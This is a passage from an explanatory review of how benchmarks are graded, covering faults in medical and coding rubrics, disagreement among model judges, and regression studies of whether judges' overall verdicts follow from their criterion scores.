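Mohl and colleagues assumed that a scanner would detect half of the flaws. At that rate, the chance falls below 5 percent after about 120 transcripts. If the scanner detects 25 percent, as GPT-5.4 did for missing requirements, this takes about 240 transcripts.

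Scanners can't detect a fault that doesn't appear in the transcript, and Mohl and colleagues give problems with the scoring function as an example. Fetanat's uncalled tests are another. Fetanat recommends negative controls, which are submissions that the grader should reject. An empty or deliberately wrong program would have exposed the uncalled tests, and an agent that does nothing exposes TAU-bench's lenient rule.

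The opposite control is a reference solution, which should pass. *Auditing DeepSWE*, an outside review of Datacurve's benchmark, discusses a reference solution that fails its own tests. But neither control would catch the flaw in the Pylint task, because its reference solution contains `get_annotation` and an empty submission doesn't. To find that flaw, someone who has seen only the task description has to write a second correct solution.

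## Rubrics that leave room for interpretation

A program can check a bug fix or a changed reservation, but not whether medical advice is safe and complete. Evaluations of such answers usually combine a rubric with a model judge. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of rubric. Holistic rubrics produce one overall mark, analytic rubrics produce a mark on each of several dimensions, and atomic rubrics consist of yes-or-no statements. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, uses atomic rubrics.

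### How a rubric produces a score

Each HealthBench conversation has its own criteria. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) describes the grading in HealthBench Professional, a newer version with 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria. Physicians write the criteria and assign each one points, which are negative if the criterion describes something an answer shouldn't do. A model judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

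score = points for all the criteria met / total of the positive points

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a two-year-old's fever at home. The table shows an invented rubric and a judge's verdicts on one answer.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek urgent care | +6 | Yes |
| Suggests at least one of the following: rest, extra fluids, light clothing | +6 | Yes (fluids only) |
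| Asks for the child's weight before giving a dose of medicine | +4 | No |
| Uses plain language | +4 | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin | −8 | No |

The positive points add up to 20 and the answer earns 16, so it scores 80 percent. If it also recommended aspirin, which is dangerous for young children, it would score 8 out of 20, or 40 percent. An answer that recommended aspirin in plain language and did nothing else would score −20 percent. Some benchmarks, such as the medical benchmark LiveMedBench, raise negative scores to zero.

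The verdicts depend on how the judge reads each criterion, even though the arithmetic that turns them into a score is exact. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had two model judges grade the same research reports against 931 yes-or-no criteria. The reports by OpenAI's Deep Research scored 62.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 77.1 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. The judges disagreed on 27.9 percent of verdicts about critical analysis, but on 14 to 15 percent of those about listing items or about depth.

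### Faults in rubrics

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes nine faults that experts found in real rubrics. The table shows seven of them, with examples adapted from the paper.

| Fault | Task | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective terms | Summarise a study | 10 points if the summary is "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Bundled requirements | Summarise an article | 10 points if the summary is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
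| No means of checking | Add up 30 invoices | 10 points if the totals are correct, with no totals supplied |
| Missing criteria | Write a 200-word email with a subject line | Points for tone, grammar and spelling only |
| Redundancy | Write an essay | 5 points each for clear writing, clarity of prose and being easy to understand |
| Points without better work | Make a recommendation | 5 points for at least ten pros and 5 for at least ten cons |
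| Wrong or overly strict requirements | Write a haiku about winter | 5 points for at least five academic citations |

Two careful graders can reach different scores when a rubric uses subjective terms, bundles requirements together or relies on facts they can't check. A rubric with any of the other four faults may give the same score every time, but the score is poor evidence of how well the model did the task, as when any grader would give 5 points for ten irrelevant pros.

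The points can also be out of proportion to the importance of the criteria. In another example from the paper, a decision memo earns 5 points each for its filename, its headings and one statistic, but only 1 point for recommending the right decision. A memo that recommends the wrong decision can therefore score 15 out of 16. When Aich and colleagues compared 48 expert-written rubrics with a panel's view of which criteria were essential, 10 tended to give more points to criteria the panel considered less essential. The panel consisted of experts simulated by GPT-5.5, so the experts who wrote the rubrics may have been right. The comparison also used the weights stated in the rubrics, which can differ from those implied by a judge's overall verdicts.

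Dixit and Hosseini used an earlier version of this taxonomy to look for faults in HealthBench Professional. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 reported each fault, and how often a majority of five models did.

| Fault | GPT-5.4 | Most of five models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or overly strict requirements | 65.4% of criteria | 55.9% |
| Subjective terms | 40.7% of criteria | 16.4% |
| Bundled requirements | 29.6% of criteria | 11.3% |
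| No means of checking | 23.3% of criteria | 20.6% |
| Missing criteria | 97.7% of conversations | 89.1% |

These figures are rough, because the share of rubrics that a model could satisfy without doing better work ranged from 1.6 to 41.9 percent, depending on which of the five models checked for the fault. The models also disagreed about which criteria were faulty. Their average kappa for each fault was between 0.08 and 0.30, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed much more when they graded answers with the same criteria, with a kappa of 0.74 to 0.88. Many criteria that a model flags as faulty must therefore still produce consistent verdicts.

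Models may also report too many faults. Aich and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 60 expert-written rubrics mixed with 480 copies in which they had planted a fault. It recognised only 18 percent of the originals as sound, and only a third of the rubrics it called misaligned had been altered to have that fault. Some of the originals may have had real faults, but the high rates for HealthBench Professional still need confirmation from physicians.

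The evidence on bundled requirements is stronger because Dixit and Hosseini measured how bundling affects scores. They split each bundle into separate criteria, divided its points equally among them and had the same judge grade the same answers again. In the fever example, splitting the criterion would give the answer 2 of the 6 points for home care and lower its score from 80 to 60 percent. If the original criterion had required all three kinds of home care, the answer would have received no points for it and scored 50 percent, and splitting would have raised that to 60.

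Scores moved in the expected directions. Splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average score in the conversations that had them, by 8.4 points when the model graded its own answers and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded them. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points in the conversations that had them. A judge that had only become stricter or more lenient would have moved both sets of scores in the same direction.

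Across the whole benchmark, splitting both kinds of bundle lowered six models' scores by only 0.6 to 2.9 points and left their ranking unchanged. On MentalHealthBench, where more than half of the "at least one" bundles are penalties, most scores rose slightly. Dixit and Hosseini recommend splitting bundles but acknowledge that the physicians may have intended the original rule. A parent, for example, may need only one piece of advice on home care.

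### Conventions that raters learn

Human raters often learn how to apply a rubric from training and the answers they see, so their scores can reflect rules that the rubric doesn't contain. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) looked for such rules by comparing model judges with human raters on data from seven benchmarks. The model judges were three language models and Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

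The largest differences were on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Trained raters had marked each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits. For grammar, level 2 means "many errors", level 3 "some errors" and level 4 "minimal errors". The rubric doesn't define "some". Raters who have read hundreds of learners' essays may take "some" to mean a typical number for a learner, while a judge that compares the essay with a native speaker's writing would give a lower mark.

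The judges' grammar marks fit this explanation. They were one to two levels below the raters' on average, although about a quarter of a level of that gap came from rounding up the average of the two raters' marks. The judges matched the human mark on 0.4 to 19.0 percent of essays, whereas the two raters matched each other on 50.4 percent. Both raters gave one essay a 2, and every judge gave it a 1. Gemini 3.8 Flash reported errors in nearly every clause, which fits the description of level 1, "errors in grammar and usage throughout".

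The judges did better on cohesion, where the levels describe things a reader can point to, such as transitional words. They matched the human mark on 35.8 to 44.6 percent of essays, close to the raters' 45.3 percent. Adding one level to every mark the judges gave, across all six traits, raised their agreement with the human marks to near or above the raters' agreement with each other. This suggests that the judges' main problem was marking about one level too low. But Rao and Callison-Burch chose this adjustment after seeing the results.

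In another comparison, two sets of chatbot replies were scored on an identically worded three-level criterion for how engaging a reply is. The judges' marks were 0.73 to 1.03 levels lower than the raters' in the set where raters gave the top level 59 percent of the time, but at most 0.31 levels lower in the set where raters gave it 35 percent of the time. The raters may have judged each reply against others in the same set.

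Sometimes human raters' marks contradict the rubric. Two of three raters chose "entirely accurate" for an answer that said LED televisions create images with light-emitting diodes. The judges chose "partially accurate", and the language models pointed out that these televisions are LCD screens with LED backlights. Here the written criterion predicts the judges' mark better than the raters', so a judge that disagrees with people hasn't always misapplied the rubric.

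Rao and Callison-Burch call their account exploratory because they inferred the conventions from the judges' errors. The judges might also share habits from similar training data, apply all criteria too literally or tend to avoid top marks, and the data can't separate these causes. Perplexity's Decider, which works like Jev, doesn't fit the account. It had the same ELLIPSE descriptions and no example essays, yet in one of its modes it matched the human marks 51.0 percent of the time, compared with 51.4 percent for the raters. Nothing in its published training data explains this result. A better test would give the judges example essays for each level, or give the descriptions to people without the raters' training.

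### The whole rubric or one criterion at a time

An evaluator can give a judge the whole rubric in one prompt or ask about each criterion separately, as the *Autorubric* software does by default. Rao and Callison-Burch argue that asking separately makes a good impression on one criterion less likely to raise the marks on others and helps evaluators find unreliable criteria.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways to grade with a rubric:

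- Single rubric: the judge reads the whole rubric in one prompt and gives one score.
- Metaprompting: a model first rewrites the rubric with more explicit rules and examples.
- List of items: the judge gives a yes or no on each item in a separate call, and a program adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition: a model breaks a descriptive rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
- Prompt optimisation: a program revises the prompt repeatedly to reduce errors on artificial examples.

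The table shows GPT-4.1's average error against expert scores, as a percentage of the scale. The tests covered school essays, responses to harmful requests, biology questions and an agent's attempts to order DNA.

| Method | Essays | Harmful requests | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4 | 9.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Metaprompting | 13.1 | 43.6 | 12.9 | 13.3 |
| List of items | not tested | not tested | 14.4 | 8.6 |
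| Criteria decomposition | 13.6 | 23.5 | not tested | not tested |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2 | 46.9 | 12.2 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was the best or nearly the best method in every test. Separate calls reduced the error for the three smaller models on the biology questions, which had up to 22 items each. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3 to 15.5 percent, but the improvements for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini were small enough to be due to chance. On the DNA orders, separate calls increased the error for all five models.

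These results are weaker evidence against detailed rubrics than they appear to be in the table. The experts had graded the essays and biology answers with the same rubrics that the single-rubric method used, which favours that method. Metaprompting's error on harmful requests was almost identical for four of the five models, so the rewritten prompt may have been faulty. The judges were all models of GPT-4.1's generation or earlier, and none was a reasoning model.

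Rao and Callison-Burch compared judges, including newer models, giving them either the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time and asking for a verdict on every criterion in both cases. The main findings were the same, including the low marks on ELLIPSE. Providing the whole rubric at once cut the cost of running the language models by roughly 18 to 45 percent.

### Whether more detail helps

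Detailed criteria don't guarantee consistent scores. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had an agent read the code for each SWE-bench Verified task and write weighted yes-or-no criteria. GPT-5.4 then judged proposed fixes without running them. One task was to set new default permissions for uploaded files. Four of the fixes made the same effective change and nothing else, yet three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24.

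Gerek and colleagues attribute this gap to the judge. A single line of code determines whether the fix meets the rubric's criteria for the new default, for keeping a user's own setting and for letting users opt out. When several criteria depend on one fact, a judge that misreads it can deny the fix most of its points.

Such large inconsistencies seem to be uncommon. When GPT-5.4 judged 400 fixes five times with the same rubrics, its verdicts varied on only 4.8 percent of fix-criterion pairs. Writing a new rubric for the same task changed a fix's score by 0.11 on average, so the choice of criteria caused more variation than the judge did.

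Detailed criteria can also penalise good work. The projects' original fixes scored 0.81 on average, and 59 of the 500 met every criterion. Some of these fixes may have shortcomings, and the judge may have made mistakes, but some criteria were too specific. In a task about a crash caused by an impossibly large year, the rubric required the code to return its usual fallback text. The original fix, which returns a fixed string instead, scored 0.77, while nine fixes that failed the official tests scored 1.0.

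More criteria didn't make the scores more informative either. Gerek and colleagues compared rubrics averaging 10.4, 12.3 and 22.8 criteria on 44 tasks. At all three lengths, a fix that passed the tests had about a 75 percent chance of outscoring one that failed.

Detail is most likely to help when it settles a question that graders would otherwise answer differently, such as how many errors count as "some". Graded examples can also settle such questions. In tests of *Autorubric* on university chemistry answers, giving Gemini 3 Flash five graded examples raised its agreement with the human graders from 78.0 to 80.7 percent. That is 22 more matching verdicts out of 819, and some of the gain may be chance.

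## Whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its criteria

HealthBench combines its criteria with a fixed formula, but many pairwise evaluations let the judge decide how to combine them. The judge compares two answers on criteria such as correctness and style, then picks an overall winner. If that choice depends on something other than those criteria, the rubric predicts the score poorly, however clear each criterion is.

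Researchers can test this without knowing which answer is better. They collect a judge's criterion scores and overall verdicts for many pairs of answers and measure how well the scores predict the verdicts.

### How to estimate a judge's weights

Suppose two judges compare answers A and B on five criteria, using a scale from −2 (B is much better) to +2 (A is much better). They give identical scores on every criterion but weight the criteria differently.

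| Criterion | Score from both judges | Judge 1's weight | Judge 2's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Completeness | +1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Safety | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Conciseness | −1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Style | −2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Weighted total | | +0.4 | −0.7 |

Judge 1 chooses A and judge 2 chooses B. A rubric that lists the five criteria without weights allows both verdicts.

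Real judges don't report their weights, so researchers estimate them with a regression, a calculation that finds the weights that best predict the verdicts:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε

Here o is the overall verdict, each f is a criterion score, each β is a weight (β₀ is a constant), and ε is the error. R-squared compares the errors with the total variation in the verdicts:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the verdicts and their average)

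If judge 1 used the same weights for every pair and its verdict were the weighted total, R-squared would be 1. It would fall if the judge also favoured longer answers and length were unrelated to the criteria. Judge 2 could also have an R-squared of 1, even if the evaluator cares far more about correctness than style. A high R-squared therefore doesn't mean that the judge used the weights the evaluator wanted.

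### Style and the overall score

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 prompts in which a model judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The researchers changed the judge's prompt to ask for a preference on each of five criteria as well as an overall preference. The table shows how closely models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged over four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic.

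| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The researchers conclude that judges favour style and completeness when the prompt doesn't say how to prioritise the criteria. But each correlation involves only one criterion. A model with better style may also give more complete and correct answers, so the correlations don't establish which quality the judges rewarded. Most models also had nearly identical safety scores, so safety could have little effect on the ranking, however heavily the judges weighted it.

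A second experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers altered the highest-scoring model's answers and had the judge score them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13 percent. Shortening the answers as much as possible lowered it by 63 percent, and rewriting them in a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96 percent. The judge clearly penalised sarcasm heavily. But the sarcastic rewrite changed the whole answer, while the factual error changed only one statement, so the results don't show how much weight the judge gave tone relative to accuracy.

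### Schematic adherence on Arena-Hard Auto

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) applied the regression to individual verdicts on the same benchmark. It introduced the term "schematic adherence" for the share of variation in a judge's overall verdicts that the judge's own criterion scores explain.

They tested four judges: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the open reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B. In a single response, each judge compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then considered how much each criterion should count for the task and gave a verdict on a five-level scale. They prompted each judge to use no other criteria and to choose a tie when in doubt.

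As well as the linear formula above, the researchers fitted a polynomial one:

o = β₀ + Σ βⱼfⱼ + Σ βⱼⱼfⱼ² + Σ βⱼₗfⱼfₗ + ε

The squared terms let a criterion have a larger or smaller effect at the ends of its scale. The products let the effect of one criterion depend on another, so style might matter less when one answer is much more correct. Schematic adherence is the higher of the two R-squared values. The ranges in the table cover two sets of evaluated models.

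| Judge | Variation left unexplained | Linear R² | Polynomial R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | 0.703 | 0.738 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% | 0.518 | 0.554 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 51.9% | 0.459 | 0.481 |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 60.0–60.6% | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 70.8% | 0.260 | 0.292 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 87.4–90.5% | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 |

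On average, the criterion scores left about 55 percent of the variation unexplained. The polynomial formula explained only 2 to 4 percentage points more than the linear one, so simple interactions between criteria account for little of the rest. Reasoning before judging helped both open models.

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't apply the rubric as instructed. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites their results and treats √(1 − R²) as the fraction of variation that comes from outside the rubric. For GPT-4o-mini that formula gives 0.51, but the unexplained share is 1 − R², or 26 percent. The square root measures the typical size of the regression's errors relative to the spread of the verdicts. Some of the 26 percent may also have nothing to do with ignoring the rubric, because it includes everything the regression fails to predict.

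### Other causes of a low R-squared

One possible cause is failed answer extraction. When the program couldn't find a score in the judge's output, Feuer and colleagues recorded "no preference". On the two sets of models in the table, this happened to 0.06 percent of GPT-4o-mini's criterion scores, 0.6 to 5.2 percent of QwQ-32B's and 8 to 17 percent of DeepSeek-R1-32B's. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, extraction failed for 33 percent of safety scores but at most 6 percent of scores on any other criterion.

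The judge with the fewest failures has the highest R-squared, and the judge with the most has the lowest. A simple calculation shows how much of this the failures could explain. Suppose that a judge's verdicts follow perfectly from its criterion scores, and that wins and losses balance. If a share q of the pairs lose all their criterion scores but keep their verdicts, the expected R-squared is

R² = 1 − q

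A failure rate of 17 percent would therefore lower R-squared from 1 to 0.83. The loss is larger when one side wins most of the time, but only extremely lopsided results would lower R-squared to DeepSeek-R1-32B's 0.13. For QwQ-32B without reasoning, about 60 percent of the variance was unexplained whether extraction failed for 0.8 or 5.2 percent of its scores. Missing scores are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the low R-squared values, although scores the extractor misread could lower R-squared more.

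A larger problem may be that the prompt instructs the judge to choose weights for each task, while the regression fits one set of weights to all tasks. Suppose a judge bases its verdict entirely on correctness for half the tasks and entirely on style for the other half. If the two criteria are uncorrelated and vary equally, the best single set of weights gives each of them 0.5. R-squared is then only 0.5, even though the judge follows its criteria perfectly and adapts its weights as instructed.

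This explanation works only if the criteria are fairly independent. If correctness and style have a correlation of 0.93, the same judge has an R-squared of about 0.97, because switching between two nearly identical scores changes little. Feuer and colleagues define a version of their method that estimates separate weights for clusters of similar questions, which would directly test whether the weights change. But their headline figures use one set of weights for each judge.

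A judge may also choose a different winner by chance when it sees the same pair again. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1 judged the same answers to 500 Arena-Hard prompts three times with identical settings. On average, its verdict changed between a win, a tie and a loss on 21.2 percent of the prompts from one run to another. This variation doesn't necessarily lower R-squared when the judge writes its scores and verdict in a single response, because both may change together. It matters more when the scores and verdict come from separate calls.

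Finally, the judge may be using a criterion that isn't in the rubric, such as answer length. Schematic adherence is meant to detect this failure, but R-squared alone can't distinguish it from the other causes. Adding answer length to the regression would test for a length effect, since R-squared should rise clearly if length affects the verdicts independently of the criteria.

### Criteria that rise and fall together

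Feuer and colleagues also found what they call factor collapse: scores on supposedly different criteria rose and fell together, as if the rubric had only one criterion. Most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93.

A high R-squared could come from a halo effect, where a grader's general impression spreads to every criterion. Suppose a judge first decides which answer is better, then gives all five criteria and the overall verdict +1 if it chose A or −1 if it chose B. R-squared would be 1 even though the criteria had no influence on the verdict. GPT-4o-mini's R-squared of 0.74 could therefore come from careful use of the rubric, a strong halo effect, or both. Experiments that reverse a criterion can help separate these explanations.

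Factor collapse also makes the weights unreliable. If style and completeness nearly always get the same score, a regression can shift weight from one to the other without making its predictions much worse. When two criteria have a correlation of 0.93, the uncertainty in each weight is about 2.7 times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The near-perfect correlation between style and overall score in *Style Outweighs Substance* is therefore weak evidence that the overall score depended on style rather than on the other criteria.

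Some of the overlap between scores on different traits is real, because a writer who organises an essay well may also have better grammar. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared model judges with trained human raters and used a statistical model to remove the overlap due to the essays' overall quality. The table shows the average correlation that remained between scores on different traits in two sets of English essays.

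| Essay set | Median for model judges | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

These results give no sign that model judges have a stronger halo effect than trained people. But Sunkavalli ran this comparison after a planned one had suggested that they do. The planned comparison is less reliable because it used different essays and rubrics for models and people, and Sunkavalli considers the question open.

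Asking about each criterion in a separate call seems to reduce the halo effect. In Sunkavalli's test on Brazilian essays, it lowered the median remaining correlation across six cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16, with a reduction for five of them. When Feuer and colleagues asked about criteria separately, the scores changed greatly, but the models' ranking stayed largely the same. They take this as evidence that their findings don't depend on scoring all the criteria together. That is weak evidence, though, because the correlations between criteria could change without changing the ranking.

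Correlations also tend to rise when researchers average scores over many prompts, because some differences between individual scores cancel out. A high correlation between models' average scores doesn't show that a judge gives the same score on every criterion for a single answer.

Criteria in other rubrics overlap less. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) found correlations of 0.45 to 0.74 between five criteria over 210 attempts, with an average of about 0.60. The paper estimates that the rubric measures two or three underlying qualities. Each criterion still added information to the decision about whether to accept the work, so correlated criteria aren't necessarily redundant.

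Feuer and colleagues combine several signs of factor collapse into an index of psychometric validity. One component measures how distinct the criteria are, and another how clearly each criterion matches its own underlying factor. The third is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently scores on different questions vary together.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that consistency statistics such as Cronbach's alpha depend heavily on which answers a judge scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 180 short science answers against ten-element checklists. A version of alpha for yes-or-no marks was 0.522 for the judge's marks and 0.523 for error-free marks of the same answers. In simulations with the same rate of judge errors, alpha ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

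Feuer and colleagues compared judges on the same benchmark, which keeps the answers constant. But Zhu points out that a judge can still get a higher alpha by repeating the same errors. R-squared also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If most pairs are nearly equal, small random errors make up a larger share of the variation in verdicts, and R-squared falls even if the judge works the same way.

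### What an Elo-style ranking hides

Arena-Hard Auto converts its verdicts into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which is closely related to the Elo ratings used in chess. It gives each model a strength, θ, and estimates the chance that model A beats model B as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The conversion counts a strong preference as three wins and a slight preference as one. After it was applied, the criteria explained almost all the variation in GPT-4o-mini's results. The linear R-squared rose from 0.703 to 0.998, and the polynomial R-squared reached 1.000. Feuer and colleagues argue that the conversion creates an illusion of stability by hiding the uncertainty in individual verdicts.

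Averaging should produce much of this increase. Suppose that differences between models on the criteria contribute a variance of 0.04 to the verdicts, and that everything else contributes random variation with a variance of 1. The criteria then explain 0.04/1.04, or about 4 percent, of the variation in individual verdicts. Averaging over 500 prompts reduces the random variance to 1/500, or 0.002, so the criteria explain 0.04/0.042, or about 95 percent, of the variation in the averages. The ranking becomes more stable because the random errors largely cancel out, which is a real improvement if the aim is to compare models.

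The polynomial result has little meaning. An Elo-style ranking has one score per model, and GPT-4o-mini judged only 12 models. With five criteria, the polynomial formula has 21 coefficients, enough to fit almost any 12 scores perfectly.

Averaging doesn't remove every kind of error. If a judge consistently favours a model because of its tone, the bias remains in the ranking. If the bias also affects the criterion scores, R-squared stays high. A single strength for each model also can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Arena-Hard Auto compares every model with the same baseline, so its results can't reveal such a cycle.

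In Yorke's three runs, GPT-4.1 mini, the model under evaluation, scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 overall, although about a fifth of the prompts changed outcome each time. Most of the changes cancelled out because similar numbers favoured each side. The model's rank among 28 models was less stable, at 11th, 7th and 11th, because several models ranked near it scored within about two points of one another. The overall score can therefore separate models that are far apart, even when individual verdicts are too unreliable to use as labels.

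### Newer judges and their priorities

The judges that Feuer and colleagues tested are far behind the leading models of 2026, and the bias-bounded evaluation paper reuses their figures without repeating the experiment. The closest thing to a replication is *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which covers 21 judges, from small open models to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3, but no commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

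The judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. They chose an overall winner for each pair and, in separate calls, said which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy and verbosity. They did not say whether having more of an attribute made an answer better. The researchers asked about each attribute twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time. This took 182.7 million calls.

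Two judges agreed on 91.9 percent of the attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner and 85.9 percent when they chose different winners. For one pair of home workout plans, 8 of 19 judges preferred A and 11 preferred B. All 19 rated B more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight rated A more insightful. The judges seem to have identified the same differences but weighted them differently.

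The 85.9 percent figure leaves out the two smallest judges, which strongly favoured whichever response came second. It also counts an attribute only when both judges gave a definite answer that stayed the same after the responses were swapped. Only 22 percent of the possible comparisons between judges that picked different winners met this condition. With a single reading of each attribute, agreement was 69.5 percent.

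Agreement was also lower on some of the attributes that matter most. When the judges chose different winners, agreement across all 21 judges was 91.5 percent on harmfulness, but 66.0 percent on the correctness of the final answer and 64.2 percent on factual accuracy. Different priorities can't fully explain why judges choose different winners if they often disagree about which answer is right.

To estimate each judge's priorities, Cao and colleagues used a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a choice between two options:

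P(judge chooses A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which answer has more of an attribute, each w is a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers split the data in half to check whether each judge had similar weights in both halves, again excluding the two smallest judges. The reliability of the weights ranged from 0.911 to 0.986, where 1 is perfect.

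The weights differed much more between judges, with an average correlation of 0.609. In a simulation where every judge had the same underlying weights, the correlation was 0.944, so estimation error accounts for little of the difference. The correlation was still only 0.575 when the researchers used one shared set of attribute comparisons for all the judges. On that shared set, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

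These results are good evidence that judges have different and stable priorities, but they don't show that priorities cause most disagreements. In one test, the regression predicted judges' choices with 82.2 percent accuracy. Replacing a judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B lowered this to 79.9 percent, and replacing the judge's attribute comparisons lowered it to 73.9 percent. The researchers warn that the two replacements aren't equally large, so the numbers don't measure the relative importance of weights and comparisons.

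Another test covered cases where two judges agreed on every attribute for which both gave a consistent answer, with at least 20 such attributes in each case. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5 percent of these cases. Some of this disagreement may be chance, because each judge gave its overall verdict only once and in one order.

The regression allows a rough comparison with schematic adherence. If both answers win equally often and errors are balanced, 82.2 percent accuracy corresponds to a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual choices, or an R-squared of about 0.41. This is similar to QwQ-32B's result without reasoning in the earlier study. Accuracy was 82.4 percent for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, apparently the same model that Feuer and colleagues tested. That corresponds to an R-squared of about 0.42, well above the 0.10 to 0.29 they found.

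The newer study used different data, 87 attributes instead of five criteria, and only two possible verdicts, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that DeepSeek-R1-32B's very low schematic adherence depends partly on how the earlier study tested it, and that a fixed set of weights still fails to predict a substantial share of verdicts by newer open judges.

### Whether a rubric can set the weights

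If a judge's priorities differ from the evaluator's, the evaluator can keep the judge's attribute comparisons and change the weights used to combine them. For each dataset, Cao and colleagues learned new weights from 75 percent of the pairs and tested them on the rest. They fitted the weights to the dataset's reference labels, which came from people, AI models or benchmark answers. Average agreement with these labels rose from 66.48 to 71.97 percent, and all 21 judges improved.

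One dataset with unusually predictable labels accounts for part of this gain, but the other 16 still improved by an average of 4 points. Reweighting also uses much more information than an ordinary verdict, because it draws on 87 comparisons in two orders. Some of the improvement may come from this extra information rather than from better weighting.

Closer agreement with the labels doesn't always mean better judgment, since the qualities that earn a better label differ between datasets. Choosing the more verbose answer matches the labels 79 percent of the time in one dataset and 27 percent in another. An evaluator who learns weights from either dataset also learns to favor or penalize verbosity the way that dataset's labels do.

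The researchers compared reweighting with a rubric. For each judge and dataset, they took the six attributes with the largest learned weights and used them as the rubric's criteria. They also fitted new weights to the same six attributes. The table shows agreement with the reference labels.

| Judge | Original prompt | Rubric with six criteria | Six attributes, reweighted | All 87 attributes, reweighted |
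|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 72.0% |

The rubric helped every judge, but reweighting the same attributes helped three of them more. Cao and colleagues argue that a rubric lists the criteria but leaves the judge to decide how much each one matters and how to resolve conflicts between them, so it doesn't directly control the weights. Reweighting sets each attribute's contribution by calculation.

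They also estimated the judges' weights again after adding the rubric. The weights moved closer to the target for three judges, so rubrics can influence priorities, but they moved further away for Qwen3.5-4B, even though its verdicts improved. The original attribute comparisons also became worse at predicting all four judges' verdicts, by about 3 percentage points each. The rubric may have changed how the judges assessed the answers, or led them to combine the attributes in a less regular way. The experiment doesn't show how well a judge would follow a rubric with explicit numerical weights.

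Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested whether judges recognise that a rubric without weights may not determine a winner. They gave judges a list showing which answer was ahead on each of five criteria. Under the rule they set, a judge could choose a winner only if that answer was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. If each answer was ahead on something, the judge had to reply that the rule didn't decide the case. The rule explicitly banned counting how many criteria each answer won.

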